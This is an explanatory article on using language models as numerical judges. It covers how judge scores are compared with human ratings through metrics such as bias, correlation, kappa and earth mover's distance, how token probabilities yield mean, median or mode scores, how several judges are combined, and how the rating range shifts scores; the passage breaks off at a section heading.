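# Language models as numerical judges: predicting human quality ratings and correcting the errors

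## What a judge's rating is and how it is compared with a human's

A large language model is a program trained to predict what comes next in a text. Given a question, an answer and a description of good work, it can rate the answer, for example as 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Researchers call a model in this role a judge, and the practice "LLM-as-a-judge". Developers use judges to compare AI systems, monitor the quality of systems already in service, and produce feedback for training other models. Judges appeal mostly because they cost less than human raters, who need recruiting and training and must be paid again for each new model or prompt.

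The judge's rating usually stands in for one that a person would have given, so it makes sense to treat it as a prediction of that rating. These predictions can be wrong in different ways that are easy to confuse. A judge can rank a hundred answers perfectly but rate every one too low, or match the human average almost exactly while getting most of the individual ratings wrong. How much each error matters depends on how the ratings are used. Picking the best of five drafts requires only the correct order, but reporting what share of drafts is fit to send requires ratings that aren't too high or too low overall.

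### A rating request

Many requests for a rating follow the pattern of *Prometheus* (2023), which introduced a language model trained specifically to grade. The judge receives the task, the answer, a sample answer that would earn the top score, and a rubric, which describes what earns each score. It writes feedback first and then gives a whole-number score. In the example below, which follows this pattern, the question and student answer come from *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), and the rubric and reply are invented.

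| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Comment on the answer using only the rubric, then give a whole number from 1 to 5. |
| Task | What is the function of the mitochondria? |
| Answer to rate | the mitochondria is the powerhouse of the cell |
| Sample answer worth a 5 | Mitochondria make most of the cell's ATP, the molecule that cells use as a source of chemical energy. |
| Rubric | 1: wrong or off the subject. 2: on the subject, with a serious error. 3: right in general, no detail. 4: names ATP but not its use. 5: names ATP and its use. |
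| Judge's reply | The answer links mitochondria to energy but names no molecule, which fits level 3. Score: 3 |

Judge prompts differ mainly in whether they ask for an explanation with the score. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) contains two versions of the prompt for one set of tasks, BiGGen Bench. One asks for feedback followed by a score, and the other allows only the number. A BiGGen Bench prompt in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) still includes the rubric and the sample answer and asks for reasoning before the score, but adds a rule that reserves the 5 for answers with no notable flaw.

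Instead of scoring a single answer, a judge can make a pairwise comparison, in which it sees two answers and names the better one or declares a tie. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested four open models from the Llama and Qwen families on both tasks. They took pairs of chat answers, rewrote the losing answer to sound more confident, wordier or more flattering, and asked the models to judge again. The preference flipped in about 35% of cases when the models compared the answers directly, and in about 9% when they scored each answer separately. The researchers also built pairs of answers that followed their formatting instructions equally well. The models gave both answers the same score 85 to 93% of the time when scoring them separately, but declared a tie in only 2 to 7% of pairwise comparisons.

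Those models are old by now, as are the two small OpenAI models in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which showed much the same split. Their average scores for the two answers differed by 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale, too little to be statistically significant. When asked to choose, they still picked winners, but the winner often changed when the researchers repeated the question. Separate scores may be too coarse to register small but real differences. However, that does not seem to explain the formatting results, because the forced choice produced a difference even between answers that Tripathi and colleagues had built to be equal.

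Pairwise judging also requires more judgments. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) points out that pairwise preferences can be circular (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A), so ranking a set properly means comparing every pair. For 100 answers that is 4,950 comparisons instead of 100 ratings, and evaluators often run each pair in both orders because judges tend to favour one position. Separate ratings are easier to manipulate with text crafted to fool the judge, but only a rating places an answer on a scale of quality. The winner of a comparison may still be unusable, and comparisons can't show this unless the quality of one of the answers is already known.

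### The prediction problem

The judge's rating of an answer is *j*, and the human rating of the same answer is *h*. Both take one of *K* ordered levels, so *K* is 5 on a 1–5 scale. The model and its prompt stay fixed throughout. To learn how *j* relates to *h*, an evaluator needs a list of pairs (*j*, *h*) for answers that both the judge and people have rated. *Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) calls this list an anchor set. The evaluator uses it to measure how far the judge's ratings are from the human ratings, and to fit a correction that turns a new *j* into a better guess at *h*.

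The human rating *h* is the target because the judge's rating replaces it. This rating may come from one person or be the average of several, and it is not necessarily correct, because people disagree about the same answer.

### Ordered levels, and what an average assumes

The digits on a grading form are sometimes nominal labels, which only name categories. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, the mitochondria question had five such labels: 0 for correct, 1 for contradictory, 2 for partially correct, 3 for irrelevant and 4 for outside the domain. Averaging these labels makes no sense, because a correct answer (0) and one from outside the domain (4) would average to 2, "partially correct".

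A quality rating from 1 to 5 is ordinal, meaning that its levels have an order but the steps between them are not guaranteed to be equal. Because the levels are ordered, two raters who give 1 and 2 agree better than two who give 1 and 4, as Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond correlation*. Temperature is measured on an interval scale, where the distance from 10 to 20 degrees equals the distance from 20 to 30. In the rubric above, an answer moves from 4 to 5 by adding one clause about ATP, but from 2 to 3 by removing a serious error.

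Anyone who averages ratings assumes that the steps between them are equal. Suppose one system's two answers are rated 3 and 3, and another's are rated 1 and 5. Both systems average 3, but they are equally good only if the difference in quality between 1 and 3 is the same as between 3 and 5, which can't be determined from the ratings. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, cite a survey of research on text generation in which 31 of 38 papers treated such ratings as interval data, that is, as having equal steps, and only one of the 31 gave a reason.

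They also prove that averages can mislead even when the steps between ratings are equal, because raters round their judgments. For example, a rater might judge quality on a continuous scale from 0 to 5 and round up to a whole number. System X writes two texts of quality 3.0, which are both rated 3. System Y writes one of quality 2.1 and one of 3.1, which are rated 3 and 4. X has the higher average quality, 3.0 against 2.6, but the lower average rating, 3.0 against 3.5.

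Other statisticians think this worry is overstated. *Crowd-sourcing NLG Data* (2016), a study of short texts written by crowdworkers, reports averages and cites Carifio and Perla, who consider ordinary statistics "perfectly appropriate" for such scales, and Norman, who sees little danger of wrong conclusions. The disagreement is probably smaller than it looks, because in Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's proof, rounding can reverse a preference only when the true gap between two systems is less than one level. Rounding therefore can't reverse a gap of a full point, though unequal steps between levels still could. A gap of a tenth of a point, which new systems often have over old ones, deserves suspicion.

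### Agreement on order, on level and on group averages

*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026), an audit of judges on workplace tasks, illustrates the main distinction with an example. A worker with paralegal experience rates five AI-drafted case summaries on a nine-point scale, where 7 or more means acceptable, and the judge rates the same five.

| Summary | Worker | Judge |
|---|---|---|
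| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 2 |
| C | 7 | 3 |
| D | 8 | 4 |
| E | 9 | 5 |

The judge ranks the summaries in the same order as the worker, so it gets a perfect score on any measure based on ranks. But the pass rate, the share of answers rated at or above a threshold, is 60% for the worker (three summaries out of five) and zero for the judge.

A judge can therefore rank answers in the same order as humans do and still differ from them in the average and spread of its scores. Multiplying all the judge's scores by a positive number and adding a constant can move the average to any value without changing any answer's rank. A bounded scale limits these shifts, but five summaries rated on nine levels can still receive many different sets of scores in the same order.

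A judge whose overall average is right can still get group averages wrong, because its errors can differ between groups. Suppose people give system P an average of 3.0 and system Q an average of 3.4, and the judge rates every answer from P half a point higher than people do and every answer from Q half a point lower. If each system has the same number of answers, the judge's overall average matches the human average, and it orders the answers within each system correctly. But its averages are 3.5 for P and 2.9 for Q, so it wrongly ranks P above Q. Errors can also cancel out, so a judge whose individual ratings scatter widely may still produce accurate averages over a few hundred answers if it errs upward as often as downward.

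Careful evaluators report several statistics. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, uses correlations to compare order, the average size of the error to compare level, and a separate test of agreement on pass or fail, the central decision in German grading. A judge that is stricter or more lenient than humans by a constant amount can still correlate highly with them, even though its scores are far from theirs. A high correlation also does not guarantee agreement on which answers pass.

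### The measures on a worked table

The table below covers 100 invented answers, each with one judge rating and one human rating on a 1–5 scale. Each cell counts the answers with that pair of ratings.

| | Human 1 | Human 2 | Human 3 | Human 4 | Human 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 3 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Judge 4 | 0 | 10 | 25 | 15 | 0 | 50 |
| Judge 5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 15 | 12 | 30 |
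| Total | 8 | 18 | 32 | 30 | 12 | 100 |

This judge is lenient and never uses the bottom two levels. The rows show that human ratings average 1.8 when the judge gives a 3, 3.1 when it gives a 4, and 4.3 when it gives a 5. Many real judges err toward harshness instead, and the arithmetic for them is the same with the sign reversed.

Mean bias is the judge's average minus the human average: 4.10 − 3.20 = +0.90. With a pass mark of 4, the judge passes 80 answers and people pass 42.

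Mean absolute error is the average size of the difference between *j* and *h*, regardless of sign. Here it equals the bias, 0.90, because this judge never rates an answer lower than the human does. The two measures usually differ. For example, a judge that rates half the answers one level too high and the other half one level too low has a bias of zero and a mean absolute error of 1.

Exact match is the share of answers to which the judge and the human give the same rating. Here that is 4 + 15 + 12 = 31, or 31%. It counts a rating that is off by one level the same as one that is off by four.

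Pearson correlation, written *r*, measures how closely the pairs follow a straight rising line. It is the covariance (the average product of the two ratings' deviations from their own means) divided by the product of the two standard deviations. For the ratings in the table, *r* is 0.61 / (0.70 × 1.11) = 0.78. Since *r* uses only deviations from each rater's own mean, adding a constant to every judge score does not change it.

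Spearman correlation is Pearson's correlation computed on ranks. To get the ranks, we sort the answers by the judge's score and replace each score with its position in the list, giving tied answers their average position. We do the same for the human ratings. The result here is also about 0.78. Spearman depends only on order, so it needs no assumption about the size of the steps between ratings, but ties complicate it. Elangovan and colleagues note that with 100 items on five levels, at least 20% must share a rank. In the table, 50 answers share the judge's 4, and statisticians disagree about how well rank correlations work with so many ties.

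Kappa measures agreement, corrected for chance. If this judge gave its 3s, 4s and 5s at random in the same proportions, it would still match the human rating 25% of the time. Plain kappa is the judge's agreement above that 25%, divided by the remaining 75%: (0.31 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.08. The correction can be large. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the human verdict on 84.9% of pairwise comparisons from the MT-Bench collection, but its kappa was 0.51.

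A kappa of 0.08 understates the agreement of a judge whose misses are mostly by one level. Quadratically weighted kappa corrects for this by squaring the distance between ratings, so a miss by two levels counts four times as much as a miss by one. The average squared distance in the table is 1.32, and it rises to 2.54 if the same judge and human ratings are paired at random. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 1.32 / 2.54 = 0.48. *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) recommends a weighted kappa or a similar measure for ordinal ratings. Similarly, in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a judge matched the consensus of five experts on only 66.7% of its five-level scores but reached a weighted kappa of 0.84, within the range of 0.74 to 0.90 found between pairs of human experts.

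Earth mover's distance compares the two columns of totals and ignores the pairing. If the judge's ratings are piles of earth along the scale, the distance is the least work needed to turn them into the human piles, where work is the amount of earth times the number of levels it moves. Subasic and colleagues prefer it to measures that treat the levels as unordered, because it counts a rating one level off as a smaller error than a rating three levels off. Here the distance is again 0.90, since all the earth that moves goes down the scale. A low distance is little evidence that individual ratings are accurate, because shuffling the judge's scores among the 100 answers would leave the distance at 0.90 but reduce the correlation to about zero.

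Now subtract the bias, 0.90, from every judge score.

| Measure | Raw scores | After subtracting 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean bias | +0.90 | 0 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| Exact match | 31% | 48% (after rounding) |
| Pearson correlation | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Quadratically weighted kappa | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Earth mover's distance | 0.90 | 0.43 |

The shift leaves both correlations unchanged and improves every other measure. Weighted kappa improves because it equals twice the covariance divided by the sum of the two variances and the squared bias. Before the shift, that is 1.22 / (0.49 + 1.24 + 0.81) = 0.48. Afterwards, the squared bias is zero and kappa is 1.22 / 1.73, or about 0.71. This is still below the correlation of 0.78 because the judge's ratings have a standard deviation of 0.70 and the human ratings 1.11. If these were equal, kappa would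 equal the correlation. Rao and Callison-Burch derive a similar result for yes/no verdicts, where kappa equals the correlation only if judge and human give yes verdicts equally often.

Kappa also doesn't show whether a judge is lenient or harsh. Swapping the judge's ratings with the human ones turns a lenient judge into a harsh one but leaves kappa at 0.48. Rao and Callison-Burch make the same point about accuracy, kappa and correlation on yes/no verdicts, and recommend printing the full table of counts beside any single number. Their survey of 24 papers suggests that this is not yet common practice. For graded scores, authors tend to report several correlations, none of which would reveal that a judge consistently rates a full level too high.

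### Correlation first, then kappa

Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, a study from the chip maker NVIDIA, used the two kinds of measure in sequence. They had 54 models score 1,994 answers from systems that look up documents before responding. Three people had compared each answer with a reference answer and scored it 0, 0.5 or 1. Thirty-six judges passed the first test, which required a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the average of the three people's scores. For the second, the researchers computed kappa between the judge and each person. A judge passed if its kappa was no more than one standard deviation below the kappa among the people themselves, which averaged 0.80. Twenty-seven judges passed both tests. OpenAI's GPT-4o passed only the first, with a correlation of 0.818 and a kappa of 0.728.

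Han and colleagues conclude that correlation is not enough to assess a judge. Their hypothetical case shows that they are right in principle, since a judge that always scores 0.3 points too low could have a correlation of 0.95 and a kappa of 0.45. Their data support the conclusion less well, because the nine judges that the second filter removed are also the nine with the lowest correlations among the 36. A correlation threshold of 0.825 would have left the same 27. Perhaps a judge with only three levels and a reference answer has little room to put items in the right order but score them too high or too low, as the judge of the five case summaries did on a nine-level scale.

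The second filter is also less precise than it appears. The kappa formula that Han and colleagues print is unweighted, so giving 0.5 to an answer that deserves a 1 counts as heavily as giving it 0. The standard deviation that sets the cut-off comes from only three pairs of people.

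## From next-token probabilities to a single score

A judge that replies "Score: 4" usually assigns some probability to 3 and 5 as well. Two answers that both receive a 4 can differ a lot in these probabilities, and an evaluator who can see the probabilities can often predict the human rating better. The best single number to report depends on the kind of error the evaluator wants to avoid.

### Reading the score distribution

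A language model writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. At each position it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. If the reply so far is "Score:", most of the probability should fall on the tokens "1" to "5".

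Some of it falls elsewhere, for example on a line break or the word "four". Suppose the model gives 0.08 to "3", 0.40 to "4", 0.32 to "5" and the remaining 0.20 to tokens that aren't ratings. Dividing the three rating probabilities by their sum, 0.80, gives 0.10, 0.50 and 0.40. This step is called renormalising, and the result is the judge's score distribution. In symbols, the probability of rating *k* is

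*p*ₖ = P(*k*) / (P(1) + P(2) + P(3) + P(4) + P(5)).

Applying softmax to only the five rating logits gives the same result. Without renormalising, averages come out too low. In this example, multiplying each rating by its raw probability and adding up the results gives 3.44 instead of 4.30.

One rating can also correspond to several tokens, such as "4" with and without a leading space. *Counting on Thinking* (2026), a study of how language models weigh evidence before choosing an action, pools all the accepted spellings of each action, and the same method works for ratings. The opposite problem, a rating that takes up several tokens, is easier to miss. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model rated the coherence of texts from 0 to 100. The researchers checked beforehand and found that it wrote its scores one digit at a time.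 Reading only the first token would have turned an 85 into an 8, and their filter for incoherent text would have rejected every response without raising an error. They used the written scores instead, although these were mostly round numbers.

If the judge writes an explanation before its score, the program also has to find the score, and the explanation may contain other digits ("the answer makes 2 errors"). *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* looks for the requested format, such as "Rating A:". If that is missing, it uses the last position where the rating tokens have more than half of the total probability. If no position qualifies, the answer gets the lowest score, so the judge's formatting error is treated as evidence of a bad answer.

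Probabilities read after an explanation also depend on what the explanation said. Suppose a judge spots an error in half of its explanations and then gives a 3, and otherwise gives a 5. After any one explanation it looks certain, although over many runs it is evenly split. *G-VEval* (2024), a method for rating image and video captions, writes the full distribution as an average over possible explanations *R*:

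*p*ₖ = Σ P(*k* | *R*) P(*R*).

A single explanation gives only one of the terms P(*k* | *R*). That is enough when the expected score hardly changes from one explanation to the next, as G-VEval found in its experiments.

### Sampling when there are no probabilities

Where a model's provider doesn't return token probabilities, an evaluator can run the judge repeatedly and count how often it gives each score. *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) estimated its score distributions from 20 runs, and *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) averaged eight scores requested in a single call. If the true probabilities of ratings 3, 4 and 5 are 0.10, 0.50 and 0.40, the standard deviation is 0.64, and the standard error of the average is 0.23 for eight runs and 0.14 for 20. Sampling is noisier than reading the probabilities directly. However,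 each run can produce a new explanation, so the samples include variation in scores between explanations, which a single reading of the probabilities misses.

The samples follow the model's own probabilities only at temperature 1. Temperature divides the logits before softmax, and lower values concentrate the samples on the most probable score. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) ran a judge five times on each of 30 responses. The average standard deviation of the five scores was 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. The rank correlation between the judge's average score and the intended level of each response stayed at about 0.88 at all three temperatures, though this was not a hard test because there were only three widely spaced levels.

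### The best guess for each kind of error

Suppose for now that *p*ₖ is also the probability that the human rating is *k*, and call the evaluator's guess *a*.

If only an exact match counts, a guess of *a* is right with probability *p*ₐ, so the best guess is the most probable rating, the mode.

The median minimizes expected absolute error. Raising the guess by a small amount increases the error by that amount if the human rating is at or below the guess, and reduces it by that amount if the rating is above. Raising the guess therefore reduces the expected error as long as more than half of the probability lies above it, and lowering the guess does so as long as more than half lies below. Neither condition holds at the median, so moving the guess in either direction can't reduce the expected error.

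For squared error, the expected loss splits into two parts:

Σ *p*ₖ(*k* − *a*)² = variance + (*μ* − *a*)², where *μ* = Σ *k* *p*ₖ.

The guess affects only the second part, which is zero when *a* equals *μ*, the mean.

These results are much older than language models. Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024) applied them to numbers predicted by language models in *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs*, and called the method RAIL. They point out that taking the most probable output, as most users do, is the right choice only when the metric is exact match. In their example, a model predicts the star rating of a keyboard review and gives probability 0.3 to one star, 0.3 to three and 0.4 to five. The mode, 5, would be wrong by 1.8 stars on average, and the median, 3, by 1.4. The mean is also the best score for ranking items if the penalty for putting two in the wrong order is proportional to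 the gap between their true ratings.

Here are the distributions for two invented answers. Answer A is the example from above.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mode | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 4 | 4 | 4.30 |
| Answer B | 0 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 4 | 4 | 3.45 |

The mode and the median rate the two answers the same, although B has a 45% chance of a 3 or lower and A only 10%. The mean puts them 0.85 apart. But it isn't the better guess for B by every measure:

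| Guess for Answer B | Chance of exact match | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (mode and median) | 50% | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| 3.45 (mean) | 0% | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The mean also treats the steps between ratings as equal, which the mode and median do not.

With a pass mark of 4, the two probabilities of passing (a 4 or 5) are 0.90 and 0.55, so the expected pass rate is their average, 72.5%. None of the three summaries is right for estimating this rate. Both modes pass, which suggests 100%, but only A's mean passes, which suggests 50%.

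### Probability-weighted scoring

Model judges used the mean before anyone derived it this way. The usual reference is G-Eval, a 2023 method for evaluating generated text with GPT-4. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, the model first writes evaluation steps for the task, and the final score is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. The method has since spread to other fields. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), for example, used it to score from 0 to 100 how well a model's responses match human values. If the judge, GPT-4o, gives 60% to "30" and 40% to "40", the response scores 34.

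Accounts of G-Eval differ on whether it renormalises the probabilities. The formula in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* does, but *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) criticises G-Eval for using probabilities that need not add up to 1. For its own method, *TrustJudge* describes applying softmax to logits, but its printed formula applies softmax to probabilities. This flattens the distribution and would give Answer A a score of 3.26 instead of 4.30. Anyone reimplementing a published method can catch such errors by checking it on a small example like this one.

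### Does the mean predict people better?

Lukasik and colleagues tested RAIL on human ratings. For each of 1,500 sentence pairs rated for similarity from 0 to 5, they drew 16 samples from Google's PaLM 2 and took a weighted mean. Compared with the model's single most likely output, this reduced the root mean squared error from 1.078 to 1.028 for the smallest version of the model and from 0.628 to 0.610 for the largest. On the star ratings of 1,500 Amazon reviews, taking the median reduced the mean absolute error from 0.495 to 0.474 for the smallest version and from 0.294 to 0.291 for the largest. The gains were small and shrank as the model grew. The researchers note that larger models sometimes had narrower distributions, in which case the mean, median and mode nearly coincide.

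*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* is the largest comparison of mean and mode for judges. It tested GPT-4o and three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Mistral and Prometheus 2). Each item was a prompt with two responses, and the judge had to pick the one people had preferred. The items came from RewardBench, which has 2,985 in four categories, and from the 1,132 items of MT-Bench on which the human raters were unanimous. A correct pick earned 1 point and a tie half a point.

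Each of the four judges did three tasks, with and without a written explanation: scoring each response separately from 1 to 9, scoring both responses in one prompt, and naming the better one. Across five sets of items, this gave 120 comparisons between the mean and the mode, and the mean was more accurate in 92. Only 40 of these comparisons involved separate ratings, and by the printed accuracies the mean was more accurate in 33 of them.

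When responses were rated separately, almost all of the gain from using the mean came from breaking ties. Without explanations, GPT-4o gave both responses the same most likely score on 17% of RewardBench items. The mean picked the preferred response in 72% of those cases, whereas a tie counts as 50%. Breaking ties therefore added 3.7 points of accuracy, out of a total gain of 4.0 (from 84.0% to 88.0%). For Llama, the same calculation gives 6.7 of the 7.1 points gained.

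The study is good evidence that the mean contains information about how responses rank that the mode discards. It is much weaker evidence about whether the scores are at the right level, because picking a winner doesn't test that. RAIL's modest improvements are more relevant to predicting the rating itself.

### Written reasoning and the spread of scores

The same study found that explanations narrow the score distribution. When GPT-4o scored RewardBench responses separately, the average standard deviation fell from 0.82 of a level on the nine-level scale without an explanation to 0.31 with one. For Llama, it fell from 0.81 to 0.48. Dropping the explanation improved accuracy in 30 of the 40 cases where the judge gave scores and the researchers used the mean.

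However, the small judges benefited most. When the judges rated each response separately and the mean was used as the score, dropping the explanation raised accuracy on RewardBench by 6.6 to 10.6 points for the three open models but by only 0.6 points for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's accuracy on MT-Bench fell slightly. When the task was to name the better response, the small models usually did worse without an explanation. Prometheus 2 fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench, which is worse than guessing.

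Part of the narrowing probably occurs because the researchers read the probabilities after only one explanation, the one the model was most likely to write, so their distributions leave out any variation between explanations. Averaging over many explanations, which they say they did not try, might restore the lost spread while keeping the benefits of reasoning.

Later work is more favourable to reasoning, or "thinking", in models trained to do it at length. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports that judges scored 84.45 on a multilingual benchmark with thinking and 75.57 without it. *Multi-Crit* (2025), which tested judges of images and text, found that thinking helped smaller models but made little difference at around 30 billion parameters. One of the larger models got better at judging verifiable reasoning and slightly worse at judging open-ended responses. When *Are We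 on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) removed the explanation, the consistency of Qwen3-30B's judgments on hard items deteriorated by 52%, while that of DeepSeek-V3's held steady or improved.

These results contradict the 2025 findings on the mean less directly than they seem to, since none of the three reports a comparison of mean and mode, but they do make it hard to recommend dropping the explanation in general. Wang and colleagues examined both questions in one small test, comparing Llama 3.1 8B with a version trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The reasoning version's scores conflicted with its own pairwise choices in 58.75% of cases, against 29.73% for the original. Scores based on the full distribution lowered these figures to 49.28% and 23.75%, so the distribution still held useful information after long reasoning, at least in this one model. All of these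 judges are old by now, and a current reasoning model may put nearly all of its probability on one score by the time it finishes, so the mean would add little.

### What the mode loses, and what the mean loses

Wang and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds against using the mode, because it discards differences in the judge's assessment that the mean keeps. For example, a judge might assign one answer a probability of 0.9 for a score of 4 and 0.1 for a score of 3, and another answer 0.6 for 4 and 0.4 for 3. Both modes are 4, but the means are 3.9 and 3.6.

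The proof shows only that such pairs exist. Other pairs differ but have the same mean. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one judge who is split evenly between 1 and 3 and another who is certain of a 2, both of whom have a mean of 2. The theorem also doesn't establish whether people would see the difference that the mean preserves.

TrustJudge's experiments mostly measure consistency. The judge rates answers on a 100-point scale, and the program takes the mean and converts it to the original 5-point scale. A conflict occurs when the scores of two answers disagree with the judge's direct comparison of them. Conflicts fell from 23.3% with plain ratings to 14.9% for Llama 3.1 70B, and from 28.0% to 22.6% for GPT-4o. G-Eval's weighted sum already achieved most of this reduction, with 15.8% and 23.2% respectively. Some of the reduction is automatic, because two equal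 scores count as a conflict whenever the direct comparison has a winner, and means are rarely equal.

Accuracy improved much less. On the 5-point scale, TrustJudge's score was closer than the plain rating to a human-checked reference in 51.8% of cases for Llama 3.1 70B, 50.3% for GPT-4o and 45.4% for the smallest Llama. This is about what the derivation predicts. If the reference is a whole number, a plain rating can match it exactly but a mean almost never does, so counting which score is closer favours the mode. Squared error would have been a fairer test of the mean.

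### Combining several judges

A mean discards part of a judge's distribution, so it may be better to combine the distributions of several judges before taking the mean. Liu and colleagues do this with six open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Their program, JudgeMoE, raises each judge's probability for a rating to a power that reflects the judge's weight, multiplies the results across judges, and then renormalises. A small neural network trained on human ratings sets the weights separately for each answer.

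Multiplying the judges' probabilities gives more weight to ratings they agree on, but it also gives each judge something close to a veto. Suppose two equally weighted judges rated the same answer, one with the distribution of Answer A above and the other with that of Answer B. The combined probability of a 2 would be zero because one judge gave it no probability, even though the other gave it 15%.

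On ten combinations of dataset and rating scale, JudgeMoE's average Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.383, which is 0.079 higher than with equal weights. It also beat the best of the six individual judges by 0.042, but that difference was too uncertain to be conclusive. With six more combinations added, the difference was 0.039 and statistically significant, and JudgeMoE was ahead in 12 of the 16. The best single judge is a demanding baseline, because an evaluator wouldn't normally know in advance which judge is best for a dataset. However, fixed weights that account for the judges' shared errors scored only 0.025 lower than JudgeMoE.

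On translations rated from 1 to 5, JudgeMoE reached a correlation of only 0.04, compared with 0.14 for the best single judge, because one judge's scores were negatively correlated with the human ratings. Keeping the best two judges and retraining raised the correlation to 0.16. On chat responses, JudgeMoE did worse than the best single judge on both scales. The judges' errors there were highly correlated, and across the ten original combinations the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.78. At that correlation, a plain average of six equally accurate judges has only 19% less error variance than one judge, and adding more judges could not bring the reduction above 22%.

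It's also unclear how much the full distributions contribute. When the network received only each judge's mode and mean, the correlation was 0.367. Adding summaries of the probabilities, such as how spread out they were, raised it to 0.378, a difference that could be due to chance. A single larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, beat the pool in three of four comparisons, averaging 0.571 against the pool's 0.497. Most evaluators would probably gain more from using a better judge than from improving how they combine weak ones.

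### When the probabilities don't match human ratings

The derivation above assumed that the judge's probabilities are the probabilities of human ratings. Lukasik and colleagues defend this assumption on the grounds that training a model to predict text rewards it for matching the true probabilities. But that argument applies to the text in the training data, not to how people would rate a particular answer under a particular rubric. Liu and colleagues state that the best guess under squared error is the average human rating among answers that the judge gives the same score distribution, and that the mean of this distribution equals that average only if the judge is calibrated to human ratings.

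Researchers have had to sharpen the probabilities in some cases and flatten them in others. Lukasik and colleagues got their results with an effective temperature of ¼, which raises each probability to the fourth power before renormalising. This would move Answer B's mean from 3.45 to 3.87. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) compared models' answers to test questions with the distribution of human answers, and found that the larger models needed higher temperatures because they put almost all their probability on one option. Those were test answers rather than quality ratings, but they show that a model's spread can be too narrow as well as too wide. Evaluators need human ratings to find out which problem a judge has, and can use the same ratings to correct its probabilities with an ordinal model or to retrain it with a loss based on the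 mean.

An error in level can make the mean a worse guess than the mode. Suppose the judge is 0.90 too lenient, like the one in the worked table, so that people rate answers like A at 3.40 on average and answers like B at 2.55. For A, the mode of 4 is closer to the human average than the mean of 4.30 is. But subtracting 0.90 from the means corrects both answers. No single subtraction can do this for the modes, because both are 4 and the human averages differ by 0.85.

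## How the rating scale and the prompt move the scores

A judge's score also depends on the prompt, including its rating scale. When GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, scores answers on a scale from 6.0 to 7.0, its most common score is 7.0, the maximum. When it scores the same answers on a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, its most common score is still 7.0, which is only 80% of the way up the scale, so the answers appear worse.

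### The range of the scale

This example comes from *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study of scoring ranges. GPT-5-mini answered questions from six benchmarks, covering mathematics, science, programming and open-ended requests, and then scored its own answers on each range. The scoring prompts differed only in the two ends of the scale. To compare the results, the researchers rescaled every score so that the bottom of each range became 0 and the top became 100.

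When the judge's scores on a range of 6.0 to 7.0 were converted to 0–100, 16.0% were more than 10 points away from its scores on an ordinary 0–100 scale. On a range of 6.2 to 7.2, the figure was 81.5%. Limits that aren't round numbers have little effect on the scores if the number the judge tends to give is close to the top of the range. On a range of 1.3 to 2.04, for example, the judge often gave 2.0, which converts to 95, and only 12.1% of scores were more than 10 points off.

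Averages differed much less across ordinary ranges. On Arena-Hard, a set of open-ended requests, the average was 97.4 on a 0–5 scale and between 93.3 and 94.8 on the 0–10, 0–50, 0–100 and 0–1000 scales. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, all five averages fell between 86.5 and 87.8. Rankings were even more stable, with eight systems keeping the same order on both benchmarks under all six ranges tested, even though one range lowered their average on Arena-Hard by 9.8 points.

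Judges differed widely in how much their scores moved when the rating range changed. Moving from 0–5 to 0.74–1.48 shifted 5.3% of Qwen3.7-Plus's scores by more than 10 points, 12.7% of GPT-5.4's and 99.1% of Llama 3.1 8B's. The effect also depended on the language of the prompt. On Arena-Hard, the same change of range shifted 28.8% of GPT-5-mini's scores with English instructions and 53.8% with Korean ones.

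GPT-5-mini's scores depended less on the scale when the prompt also told it to give the maximum to a fully correct answer and the minimum to a completely incorrect one. For MATH-500, the share of scores on the 6.2–7.2 scale that were more than 10 points from those on the 0–5 scale fell from 64.8% to 3.2%. For Arena-Hard, it fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%, perhaps because "fully correct" has a clear meaning for a mathematics problem but not for an open-ended request.

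### Which range agrees best with people

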